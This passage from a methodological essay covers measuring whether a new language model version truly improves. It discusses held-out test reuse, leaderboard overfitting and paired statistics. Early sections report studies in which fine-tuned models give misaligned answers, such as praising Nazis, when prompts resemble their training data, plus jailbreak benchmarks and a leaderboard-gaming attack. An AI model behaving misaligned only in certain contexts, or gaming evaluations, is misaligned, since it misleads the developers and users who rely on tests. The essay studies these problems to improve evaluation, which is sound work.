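Testing only far from the training data would be a different mistake. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of ordinary helpful conversations and code with security flaws. Earlier work had found that training on insecure code alone makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions too, for example by praising Nazis. Mixing in ordinary conversations seemed to prevent this. On standard questions such as how to make a quick buck, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture.

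The researchers then asked the same questions but told the model to write its answer as a Python string, which made the input look more like the training data. With only 20% insecure code in the mixture, the rates were now 22.3% and 31.2%. Fine-tuning a model on up to 10,000 ordinary conversations after the insecure code also left it well behaved on the standard questions but misaligned when the input contained hints of code. A developer might well use this kind of fine-tuning to repair a bad version, and a test unlike the training data would then wrongly suggest that the repair had worked.

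*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour from one domain made models worse in that same domain. After Llama 3.2 3B was trained on privacy examples, 31.2% of its answers to privacy questions were misaligned, compared with 13% after training on safety examples. General alignment tests could easily miss a fault confined to one domain.

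*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes a way to measure how far a test prompt is from the training data. The researchers ran the base model, before fine-tuning, on the training prompts and on each test prompt, and recorded the activations in one of its middle layers. They averaged the activations for the training prompts and measured how closely those for each test prompt pointed in the same direction as the average. The farther a test prompt lay from the training average, the less likely the fine-tuned model was to misbehave on it. A developer could use the same measure to pick test queries at several distances. The evidence is about harmful behaviour spreading from narrow training data, so the measure may not predict how far a useful skill spreads.

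The test can also differ from the training data in the task it gives the model, even if the topic stays the same. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites a case in which standard training from human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not when it worked as an agent. A test made entirely of chat queries would have missed the agent's misbehaviour, however varied the topics.

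### When to train on the fault directly

A distant test can also miss an improvement the developer intended. Suppose one jailbreak always works on the old version and never on the new one, and 1 in 200 queries in a broad safety test use it. If nothing else changes, the broad score rises by half a percentage point, which is easy to mistake for noise. On a test of only new requests that use that jailbreak, the score rises from 0% to 100%.

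Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for a narrow fault of this kind. They object to it for agentic misalignment because they regard the test as one sign of a much broader failure. So the decision depends on whether the test covers the whole problem or only samples it. This is often hard to know in advance, but testing close variations can help. If the new version resists the jailbreak in English but not in French, it has learned something narrower than the developer wanted.

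Using several different tests can also make it safer to train a model towards a score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents invented training methods to reduce ten faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. The agents tried to raise a model's scores on three to five benchmarks per fault, without seeing the test questions. The jailbreak benchmarks, for example, disguised harmful requests by adding an adversarial string of text at the end, using a role-play persona, or rewording them.

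For each benchmark, Chen, Wen and Kirchner calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

They combined the shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them before taking a root. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, an ordinary average gives it 53%, while the geometric mean gives it zero. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by fitting only one benchmark.

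For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents did not know about. The methods chosen for further testing did better in open-ended audits for almost every fault. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve on, the result did not generalise. This fits Anthropic's experience with its scenarios, which were numerous but shared one basic structure.

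Because the researchers used the further benchmark to choose which method to audit, they treat the audit as the final test.

### Reading a near result beside a distant one

When a developer reports results on both same-source queries and an independent test, a reader can distinguish several situations that a single score would not separate. If the new version improves only on the same-source queries, it may have learned something that doesn't carry over to other queries, as happened with the instruction-following data for Tülu 3. The independent test may also be too small or too hard to show the gain, as in Schröder's later rounds. To judge which is more likely, the reader needs the independent test's margin of error and the old version's score on it.

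If the independent score stays the same while the same-source score gets worse, the training has probably introduced a fault that appears only in contexts similar to the training data. An average over both sets could hide the fault, so the developer should report the two scores separately.

Less often, the new version improves on the independent test but not on same-source queries. The old version may already have scored close to the maximum on the same-source queries. If it hadn't, something besides the practised skill must have improved, and the developer doesn't yet know what.

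The same test can also be closer to one version's training data than to the other's. Anthropic's agentic misalignment test is close to the training data of Sonnet 4.5 and far from that of Opus 4.5. Neither model trained on the test itself, but equal scores on it would be stronger evidence of good behaviour for Opus 4.5. Alongside the scores, a developer should therefore state whether each version's training included queries like those in the test.

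The independent test should count for more in a release decision whenever it better represents what users will ask. The same-source test is more useful to the team planning the next round of training. If the new version fails to improve even on the kind of query it was trained on, the training needs fixing. The team probably needs more varied data if the new version improves only on that kind of query.

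## What happens when the same held-out set is used many times?

A held-out set can overstate a version's performance even if none of the set's queries reach the training data. This happens when the developer scores several candidates on the set and releases the best, because the highest score is usually partly due to luck with those queries.

### The best of ten

Suppose a developer trains ten candidates for the next version and scores each on the same 1,000 held-out queries. Each candidate's true solve rate on the target distribution is 60%, the same as the old version's. Because the queries are a random sample, each measured score has a standard error of about 1.55 points. If the ten errors were independent, the largest would average 1.54 standard errors, so the top-scoring candidate would on average look about 2.4 points better than it is. That is more than the true gain of 2 points in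 the running example.

The surplus grows slowly with the number of candidates. It would be about 3.9 points for the best of 100 and 5.0 for the best of 1,000.

In practice, the errors are correlated because all the candidates answer the same queries. An easy batch raises every score without giving any candidate an advantage. If the errors of any two candidates have correlation ρ, the surplus is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). For example, suppose any two candidates both solve the same 54% of the queries and differ on 12%. Then ρ is (0.54 − 0.36)/0.24 = 0.75, and the surplus halves to 1.2 points. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes this effect.

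Picking the top candidate is still sensible, because candidates differ in quality. If their true scores also had a standard deviation of 1.55 points, and the errors were independent, the winner would look about 3.4 points better than the average candidate but would really be 1.7 points better. Reporting the score used to select the winner is a mistake, because that score tends to overstate its quality.

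### Which version keeps its luck

If the developer chose the old version in the same way a round earlier, it had a surplus too, on whichever queries decided that round. The comparison between the two versions therefore depends on which choices the developer made with the queries. These are the average surpluses in points, assuming independent errors and ten equally good candidates wherever there was a choice:

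| Developer's earlier use of the queries | Old version's surplus | New version's surplus | Bias in the measured gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To choose both versions | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| To choose only the new version | 0 | 2.4 | +2.4 |
| To choose only the old version | 2.4 | 0 | −2.4 |
| To choose neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A careful developer can easily end up in the second row by collecting fresh queries for each round, choosing among the new candidates on them, and then comparing the winner with the old version on the same queries. The old version loses its surplus, which came from luck on the previous set, while the new version keeps its own. In the third row, a single new candidate with a true gain of 2 points would on average score slightly below the old version.

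Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, tested how well the surpluses cancel when every model gets one. They trained 36,000 small image and language models, covering eight architectures on each of five benchmarks. In each run they tried 30 random combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, and picked the one that scored best on either a validation set or the test set. Picking on the test set raised the average test score by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 to 2.8 points on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

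Eighteen of the 40 models changed rank when only one model had this advantage. When all the models had it, only one neighbouring pair swapped places on each of two benchmarks, and the models in each pair were too close to tell apart anyway.

The cancellation was good enough for ranking but not exact. On RTE, the weakest architecture gained 2.8 points from test-set tuning and the strongest gained 1.3, so the measured gap between them was 1.5 points too small. An error of this size hardly matters for models 15 points apart, but it would hide most of a 2-point gain between successive versions.

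### A held-out subset that picks checkpoints

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used *S-SPPO*, a preference-training method, to train two open models for three rounds each, with a different third of about 60,000 queries in each round. The model wrote five answers to each query. PairRM, a small preference model, scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed the training pair. At the end of a round, the team chose the checkpoint with the highest PairRM win rate on a held-out subset of the same query collection and started the next round from it.

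No checkpoint had trained on that subset, but it served as a validation set because scores on it determined which checkpoint was kept. The selected checkpoint's PairRM score would overestimate its quality, both because the checkpoint was chosen for its score on those queries and because PairRM had also labelled the training data.

The team reported its results on other benchmarks instead. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 as the judge, the Llama 3 8B model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 34.7%, 42.1% and 46.5% after the three rounds. The team did not use AlpacaEval to choose checkpoints, and these gains are far too large to be explained by lucky choices. But the paper also plots AlpacaEval results for several values of one training setting. If a team picks a setting from such a plot, AlpacaEval becomes a validation set too.

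### When earlier scores shape later candidates

So far all the candidates could have existed before the developer scored any of them. Their number then limits how far the scores can mislead. With 95% probability, the scores of k such candidates on n queries all lie within

√(ln(40k) / (2n))

of their true values. For 1,000 queries this is 5.5 points with ten candidates and 7.3 points with 1,000. These are worst-case limits, so they exceed the average surpluses given earlier.

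Developers usually look at one model's score before deciding what to train next. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse, and *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) contrasts it with scoring a batch of finished models at once. The formula no longer applies, because the earlier scores make the later candidates depend on the held-out queries.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how reusing a held-out set can inflate scores, using an attack on a competition's public ranking. Suppose the test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions with secret answers. The attacker submits 400 sets of random guesses and keeps the sets that score above 50%. For each question, the attacker then submits the majority answer among the kept sets. By a rough calculation, this final entry would score about 57%, whereas the best single set would score about 52%. On other questions, the entry would do no better than chance.

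Ordinary language model development can resemble the attack, even though developers don't guess at random. Suppose a developer trains ten candidates, each with a different extra dataset, keeps the datasets that seemed to raise the held-out score, and trains the next version on all of them. Some of those datasets did well on these queries only by chance, and the chance gains can add up in the combined version.

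Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated a similar procedure. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined 500 of them. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on both sets.

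### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues propose putting a program between the developer and the held-out set. The developer may study the training set freely but can learn about the held-out set only through the program, which they call Thresholdout. For each candidate it works as follows:

1. It computes the candidate's average score on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. It adds a small random number to a fixed threshold, for example 4 points.
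3. If the two averages differ by no more than this noisy threshold, it returns the training average. The developer learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out average with some random noise added and deducts one from a budget. Once the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The technique of adding noise comes from differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics about a dataset without revealing much about any single entry. Because no answer depends much on any one held-out query, the developer can't use the answers to fit a candidate to individual queries.

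The guarantee is that, with a probability fixed in advance, every answer given before the budget runs out is within a chosen tolerance of the true score, however the developer uses the earlier answers. The number of candidates can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, but the number that exceed the threshold is limited to roughly the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also points out this restriction. The proof assumes that the held-out queries are independent random draws from the target distribution.

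With the constants in the proof, 100 candidates, a tolerance of 4 points and 95% confidence require more than 8 million held-out queries, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues say they did not intend these constants for direct use. With looser settings, Thresholdout worked on their 10,000 random examples, and in a second simulation it still let the analyst find attributes that actually predicted the label.

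A further difficulty with fine-tuned language models is the large gap between their training and held-out scores. In the running example, the new version solves 75% of its training queries and 62% of held-out ones. This 13-point gap exceeds the threshold, so nearly every candidate would use up some of the budget. Dwork and colleagues note that the first estimate need not come from the training set, so a developer could take it from an ordinary validation set and check it against the protected set. But a threshold of 4 points would then miss the 2.4-point surplus of the best of ten candidates. Detecting a surplus that small requires a lower threshold and many more queries.

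### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's method is simpler because it aims only to keep an accurate record of the best score so far. It gives no score to candidates that fail to improve on it.

The developer first sets a margin, say 2 points. The program scores each new candidate on the held-out set and compares the result with the best published score. If the new score is higher by more than the margin, the program publishes it, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it publishes the old best score again, no matter how far the candidate fell short.

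This reveals very little about the held-out set, because a score between 0 and 100 can rise by more than 2 points at most about 50 times, and every other candidate gets the same uninformative answer. The random-guess attack therefore gains little, since most guesses never receive their own score.

Blum and Hardt prove that, with high probability, the published score stays close to the true score of the best candidate so far. For k candidates and n queries, with a suitable margin, the error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), however the developer chose the candidates. Like the reusable holdout, the method requires queries drawn independently from the target distribution. If each competitor has a separate record, it also requires that nobody open extra accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a bound in which the required number of queries grows in proportion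 to the number of accounts. Inside a company, several teams with separate records of the same set would cause the same problem.

A second version of the Ladder sets the margin automatically, at one standard error of the difference between the candidate and the previous best on the same queries. In the earlier example, the old model alone solves 100 of the 1,000 queries and the new one alone solves 120, so the margin is about 1.5 points and a lead of 2 points would count. Equally good candidates would clear this margin by luck about one time in six, so a new score on the Ladder is weak evidence of a real gain. Blum and Hardt call this use of a significance test a heuristic.

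They also reran a real photo-rating competition with the automatic margin. Across 1,785 submissions, the ranking hardly differed from the original, which had shown little overfitting. They suggest this is because people who use a held-out set only to check whether their latest model is well ahead of their previous best are following the Ladder's rule without knowing it.

### Little overfitting on Kaggle

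The largest study of repeated use, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019), found less harm than the theory allows. It examined over a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle, where participants repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public ranking. A separate test set, used only once, decides the final ranking. The study compared the two rankings and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Tuning on a validation set is often harmless too. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that in about 60% of runs, the final settings did at least as well on new data as any the search had found earlier.

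Kaggle's rules help explain the good result. The site limits how often people can submit, and competitors who fit the public queries too closely risk losing on the final ones. A developer with only one held-out set faces neither restraint. A small surplus can also matter more when comparing two versions of a model, since one point may barely change a ranking of hundreds of teams but make up half of the gain between the versions.

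### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public ranking of language models. Visitors send a query, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the votes produce scores on an Elo-like scale. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers privately tested many variants there before a release and published a score only for the one they released. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta before Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Several of them work at Cohere, whose models compete in the same ranking.

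To see how much scores vary by chance, they submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. The paper also simulates the benefit of testing many variants, but its results are inconsistent: it reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another.

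LMArena, which runs the ranking, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the simulated gains depend on the spread between variants, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. By its analysis, testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and the advantage fades as new votes arrive. It also said the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, that any developer may test privately, and that its policy had been public since March 2024.

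LMArena's estimate is plausible. Near a 50% win rate, 3,000 votes give a standard error of about 6 Elo points, so the best of 50 equally good variants would look about 14 points too strong if their errors were independent. But the overlap between the identical copies doesn't refute the criticism, because a developer who can publish the higher of two scores benefits from that noise. An 11-point difference also matters when comparing versions, since the true lead in the running example is only 7 points.

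If the variants really differ, testing also helps the developer find a better one, which LMArena considers a good thing. Willison objected that an early reply from LMArena did not address the main complaint, that companies can test dozens of variants and publish only the best score.

Fresh votes dilute the surplus, which can't happen with a fixed held-out set. If a variant is chosen for its score on 3,000 votes and then collects 3,000 more, about half of the surplus remains in the combined score. A score based only on votes cast after the choice contains no surplus. LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would label the released model's score provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes.

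Repeated testing on a live ranking also gives the developer visitors' queries. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a training mixture from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of 500 queries with a model as judge, so the result is weak evidence about votes on the Arena itself.

### A final set and a limit on looks

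The simplest protection is to pick the best of the ten candidates on validation queries, then score that candidate and the old version once on a final set that has influenced neither. Any luck that helped a version get chosen doesn't carry over to its final score, so the measured gain is right on average. Developers already restrict who may read such queries, but they also need to restrict who sees the scores, since people can use the scores alone to guide the next round of training.

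Reusing a held-out set does more damage when there are more tests and, as Dwork and colleagues prove, when each test returns a more detailed answer. Suppose a developer tests ten versions in turn on 1,000 final queries and learns only whether each passed. The results can lead to at most 1,023 different versions, so the worst-case error is the same 7.3 points as for about a thousand candidates fixed in advance. If the developer saw each exact score, the same argument would guarantee only that the error is at most about 18 points. It therefore helps to decide in advance what result would justify a release, and to have the program report only whether the version reached it.

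Final queries become less reliable with repeated use, so a developer needs more than one set of them. *Dive into Deep Learning* recommends keeping several test sets and turning the current one into a validation set after each round. The developer should use the next set only after choosing the new version, and should score both the old and new versions on it.

A failed test also counts as a use of the held-out set. Suppose a flawed version has a 20% chance of passing a safety test by luck. If the developer retrains after each failure without fixing the flaw, and each attempt's luck is independent of the others, the chance of a pass within five attempts is 67%. Using a new final set for each attempt doesn't lower that chance, so the developer also has to count the attempts and require stronger evidence after each failure. The developer can add the set from a failed test to the validation queries,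 where the team is free to read the answers and work out what went wrong.

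## How many queries are needed to tell a real gain from noise?

Suppose the developer has avoided every bias so far and has 1,000 held-out queries, drawn at random from the target distribution, that neither version trained on and nobody used to choose a version. Both versions solve 480 of them, the new version alone solves 140, the old one alone solves 120, and neither solves 260. The scores are 62% and 60%, so the measured gain is 2 points. That happens to be the true gain, but the developer doesn't know this, and another 1,000 queries would probably have given a different figure.

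### The difference on each query

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference between the two models on each query instead of comparing their overall scores. Write d for the new version's score on a query minus the old version's. Here d is +1 on 140 queries, −1 on 120 and 0 on the other 740. The average of d is the measured gain, and its standard error is

paired SE = √( the sum over all n queries of (d − average d)² / (n(n − 1)) ).

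In the example this is 1.6 points. Someone who ignored the pairing would add the variances of the two scores and get

√(0.62 × 0.38/1,000 + 0.60 × 0.40/1,000) = 2.2 points.

The second figure is too large because it is calculated as if the two scores came from separate sets of queries, one of which might have been easier.

A 95% confidence interval is the gain plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or −1.2 to +5.2 points. It includes zero, so the developer hasn't established a gain. If the versions were equally good, a gap of at least 2 points in either direction would still occur about 21% of the time.

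This interval is still good enough if the developer made the new version to fix a safety problem, only needs to know that general ability hasn't dropped by more than 2 points, and chose that limit beforehand.

Published reports seldom include the result for each query, which is needed to calculate the paired standard error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared a very large number of model pairs and found that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of one model's score alone. The old version's standard error is 1.55 points, so this approximation works well here. Successive versions that agree on more queries would have a smaller paired error.

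These intervals rely on a normal approximation, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against for tests with fewer than a few hundred queries. With right-or-wrong scores, an exact sign test is easy to use instead. Suppose that on 50 queries the new version alone solves 8 and the old one alone solves 3. The approximation gives a p-value of 0.13, while the sign test gives 0.23, the chance that eleven fair coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 8 to 3.

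### How large a set to collect

To have a good chance of detecting a true gain of δ, the developer needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Var(d) / δ²

queries. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gain (the test's power). Var(d) is 0.26 in the example, so detecting 2 points takes about 5,100 queries. Without pairing it would take about 9,300.

With 1,000 queries, the power is about 24%. The new version would score lower than the old one in about one comparison in nine, despite being better. The smallest gain that 1,000 queries can detect with 80% power is 2.8 standard errors, or 4.5 points.

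The number of queries depends heavily on how often exactly one version succeeds:

| True gain | One version alone succeeds on 26% of queries | On 10% of queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 points | 810 | 310 |
| 3 points | 2,260 | 860 |
| 2 points | 5,100 | 1,950 |
| 1 point | 20,400 | 7,840 |

Detecting a gain from win rates can take even more queries. In the example, 74% of comparisons are ties, and a 2-point gain in correct answers is a win rate of 51%. If the judge must pick a winner on every query, detecting that win rate takes about 19,600 comparisons, because the judge's arbitrary choices between equally good answers add noise. Without ties, detecting the largest pre-launch win rate between successive Meta versions, 52.5%, would take about 3,100 comparisons, and detecting the smallest, 50.2%, would take about 490,000.

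Public rankings often show gaps too small for their tests to detect reliably. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) applied the paired formula to 40 comparisons between models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The benchmark had too few questions for any of the seven gaps of 2 points or less, but enough for every gap above 5 points. One model's 0.46-point lead on 10,042 questions was barely significant (p = 0.049), but detecting a gap that small with 80% power would take about twice as many questions.

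### Several answers to each query

Some of the noise comes from the choice of queries, and some from the models' answers, which vary between attempts. The developer can reduce the second kind by having each version answer every query K times and averaging the scores. In Miller's formula, Var(d) then becomes

ω² + (σ²_new + σ²_old) / K,

where ω² is the variance across queries in the difference between the two versions' chances of success, and each σ² is the average variance of a version's score when it answers the same query again.

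Suppose ω² is 0.06 in the running example and the two σ² terms add up to 0.20. With five answers per query instead of one, Var(d) falls from 0.26 to 0.10, and the standard error on 1,000 queries falls from 1.6 points to 1.0. Detecting a 2-point difference would take about 2,000 queries instead of 5,100. But each version would have to generate 10,000 answers instead of 5,100, so repetition is worthwhile when good queries are harder to get than answers.

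Wang found that when models are compared in pairs, the noise from answers is usually larger than the noise from queries, so averaging over several answers to each query can help a great deal. Wang estimates that two models that solve about half of HumanEval's 164 problems must differ by about 11 points for a significant result without pairing, or about 8 points with it. If the analysis also uses averaging, 2 to 4 points can be enough.

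The spread of scores across repeated runs of the same test measures only part of the noise, because it leaves out the luck in which queries the test contains. A model that always gave the same answers would have a spread of zero, even on a test of ten queries. The standard deviation of about 1.5 points that Lambert reports for GPQA is this kind of spread, and on MMLU it was only 0.22 points.

Developers sometimes lower the temperature to make answers repeatable, but Miller advises against it. Take a true-or-false test on which the model's chance of being right varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature zero, each chance above one half becomes 1 and the rest become 0. The variance of a single answer's score stays at 1/4, but all of it now comes from differences between questions, so averaging repeated answers to each question can't reduce it. At the normal temperature,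 averaging enough repeated answers could bring it down to about 1/12.

Five answers to one query don't count as five queries. The developer should first average the scores for each query, then calculate the standard error from those averages. This requires a record of which query each answer belongs to, and Schröder's later training rounds lacked one.

### Related queries

The formulas so far also assume that the queries are independent. If ten queries come from one template, a version that handles the template well will tend to gain on all ten. The standard error then has to treat the template as the unit:

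clustered SE = (1/n) × √( the sum over clusters of (the sum of (d − average d) within the cluster)² ).

Miller gives examples of how much accounting for clustering changes the standard error of a single model's score. DROP, a reading test, asks several questions about each passage, and the standard error of an Anthropic model's score was 1.34 points when clustering was accounted for and 0.44 when it was not. On MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in several languages, the figures were 1.62 and 0.86.

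Clustering raises the required number of queries by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of queries per cluster and ρ is the correlation between the differences within a cluster. With ten queries per template and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so detecting a gain of 2 points would take about 14,300 queries from 1,430 templates. Writing more variants of the same 100 templates would never be enough, because the standard error couldn't fall below 2.3 points.

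What counts as a cluster isn't always obvious. Kotawala compared neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions. Four of the nine gaps in score were too small for a test of that size. When Kotawala treated the 14 subjects as clusters, six were too small, including a gap of 6.6 points that came mainly from certain subjects. With the questions grouped by difficulty instead, all nine were too small.

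Clustering by subject makes sense if the developer wants to know about subjects that aren't in the test. If users will ask about exactly these 14 subjects in these proportions, the subjects aren't a random sample from a larger set, and the ordinary paired error is more accurate.

### Variation between training runs

Two training runs on the same data produce different models, because chance affects the order of the examples and often the starting values of some weights. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the random seed that controls these choices. On a test of 1,000 questions, the three models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This spread was larger than any effect they had been trying to interpret from changes to the data or the training method. The model that scored 68.7% did much worse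 on logic questions and left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others.

The standard deviation between the Greek runs was 4.4 points, and other studies found both smaller and larger values. In *PRISM* (2026), it was below 0.6 points on most benchmarks over three runs. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), it was mostly between 1 and 3 points, with a maximum of 6.9. For alignment, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 2.1 points from the fine-tuning seed but only 0.15 from sampling answers, so collecting more answers from one model would hardly have made a comparison of training methods more reliable.

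When a developer is choosing which of two finished versions to release, the paired standard error is the right one, because users will get these particular weights and it doesn't matter how other training runs would have turned out. But if the developer wants to know whether the new training data is better than the old, there is only one run to judge each dataset by. With a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, however many queries the developer uses.

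The number of runs needed for each dataset is about

2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × τ / δ)²,

where τ is the standard deviation between runs. This leaves out the error from queries. To detect an average gain of 2 points, the developer needs about 4 runs per dataset if τ is 1 point, 35 if it is 3, and 76 if it is 4.4, as in the Greek experiment. Few developers can afford 76 runs, so claims that a dataset caused a small gain often rest on very little. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against borrowing τ from another model or set of tasks, because it depends on both.

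### Training queries beside held-out queries

The same method can measure how much of a gain on the training queries is due to having trained on them. The developer scores both versions on both sets:

| Queries | Old version | New version | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 60% | 75% | 15 |
| Held-out | 60% | 62% | 2 |
| Difference | 0 | 13 | 13 |

The excess is 15 − 2 = 13 points, which is the new version's optimism minus the old version's. If each set has 1,000 queries and each gain has a standard error of about 1.6 points, the excess has a standard error of √(1.6² + 1.6²), or 2.3 points. The 95% interval for the excess runs from about 8.5 to 17.5 points. The developer can therefore be confident that the training queries exaggerate the gain, even without having established that the new version is better.

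Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. Lesci, Meister and colleagues used it in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) to measure how much language models memorised parts of their pretraining data. The design assumes that, if the new version hadn't trained on the training queries, it would have gained as much on them as on the held-out ones. It also assumes that the old version didn't train on the training queries. If it did, the excess is only the difference between the two versions' optimism.

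A random split makes the first assumption true on average. *Data Contamination* (2022) used one to measure the effect of leaked test questions. It put a random part of a test into a model's pretraining data, then compared the model's scores on that part with its scores on the rest. Without a random split, the old version's scores are a partial check. If the old version does much better on one set than on the other, the sets differ in difficulty.

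A difference in difficulty can produce an excess with no optimism at all. Suppose the new version's odds of solving any query are 1.5 times the old version's, whether or not it trained on the query, and that the training queries are harder than the held-out ones:

| Queries | Old version | New version | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 50% | 60% | 10.0 |
| Held-out | 90% | 93.1% | 3.1 |

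The excess in the table is 6.9 points, all of it due to the difference in difficulty. If the training queries were the easier ones, the excess would be −6.9 points and could hide real optimism of that size.

The distortion is greatest near the ends of the scale. If the old version already solves 99% of the held-out queries, the gain on them can't exceed 1 point, and the excess will look large however well the new skill carries over. The ceiling is often lower than 100%, because according to Lambert, wrong reference answers make most benchmarks level off at 90 to 95%. A real improvement may also fail to show if both versions score close to 0%, as on Schröder's examination.

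Converting the scores to odds would correct the example above, but only by assuming the same change in odds for every query. Choosing held-out queries so that the old version scores the same on both sets is worse, because selecting on one run's results brings back regression to the mean. Splitting the pool at random before training avoids the problem.

The held-out queries must not be reworded copies of the training queries. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) fine-tuned four models on 100 test questions, with four seeds each. Compared with questions left out of training, the models gained 25 points on those 100 questions and 19 points on paraphrases of them that were not used in training. A developer who used the paraphrases as the held-out set would have measured a gap of only 6 points between training and held-out questions, instead of 25.

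### A third set, collected through the old version

A random split of the pipeline's queries gives a fair estimate of the excess, but both halves share any bias from collection, such as the bias that comes from using the old version's conversations or failures. To detect this, the developer needs both a held-out part of the pipeline's queries and an independent set collected without either version. For example:

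| Queries | Collected through the old version | New version trained on them | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Yes | Yes | 15 |
| Held out from the same collection | Yes | No | 6 |
| Independent | No | No | 2 |

Training on the exact queries accounts for 15 − 6 = 9 points. The remaining 4-point difference, between the second and third sets, comes from how the developer collected the queries or from the new version's practice on that kind of query. Collecting another set in the same way, but through the new version, can help separate these causes. If the gain on that set drops well below 6 points, collection is probably responsible, because the collection bias now works against the new version while the effect of practice should stay about the same.

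In this example, 1,000 queries per set would be too few. The 4-point difference has a standard error of 2.3 points, and detecting it with 80% power would take about 2,500 queries per set.

### What to report

Miller suggests giving the difference between two models with its standard error, confidence interval and the correlation between their scores, along with the number of queries and clusters. A comparison of versions also needs some history. For the running example, a full report would contain:

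| Item | Running example |
| --- | --- |
| Versions | Same base model, one training run each |
| Queries | 1,000 unrelated requests, drawn at random from the target distribution and collected without either version |
| Exposure | Neither version trained on them; how the developer searched for copies, and what it knows about the base model's data |
| Earlier use | None; the developer chose the new version on other queries, and says from how many candidates |
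| Answers | One per query, with the same temperature and tools for both versions |
| Judge | A checking program, and whether training used it too |
| Scores | Old 60%, new 62%; 120 solved only by the old version, 140 only by the new |
| Gain | +2.0 points, paired standard error 1.6, 95% interval −1.2 to +5.2 |
| Smallest gain detectable with 80% power | 4.5 points |
| Gain on training queries | +15 points, reported separately |

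If the developer can't publish the queries, it can still publish each version's score on each query, with an anonymous ID for the query and a label for its cluster. Other people could then check the standard error or compare a later version with these two versions.

The report should also list every benchmark the developer ran. With ten independent benchmarks and no real change, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 40%. Stopping rules matter for the same reason. Someone who keeps adding queries until the gain becomes significant will eventually get a significant result by luck. In Kotawala's analysis of MMLU-Pro, a test that lets the developer stop at any point and still be valid needed about 2.15 times as many questions as a test with a fixed size. For a gain of 2 points in the running example, that would mean about 11,000 queries instead of 5,100.
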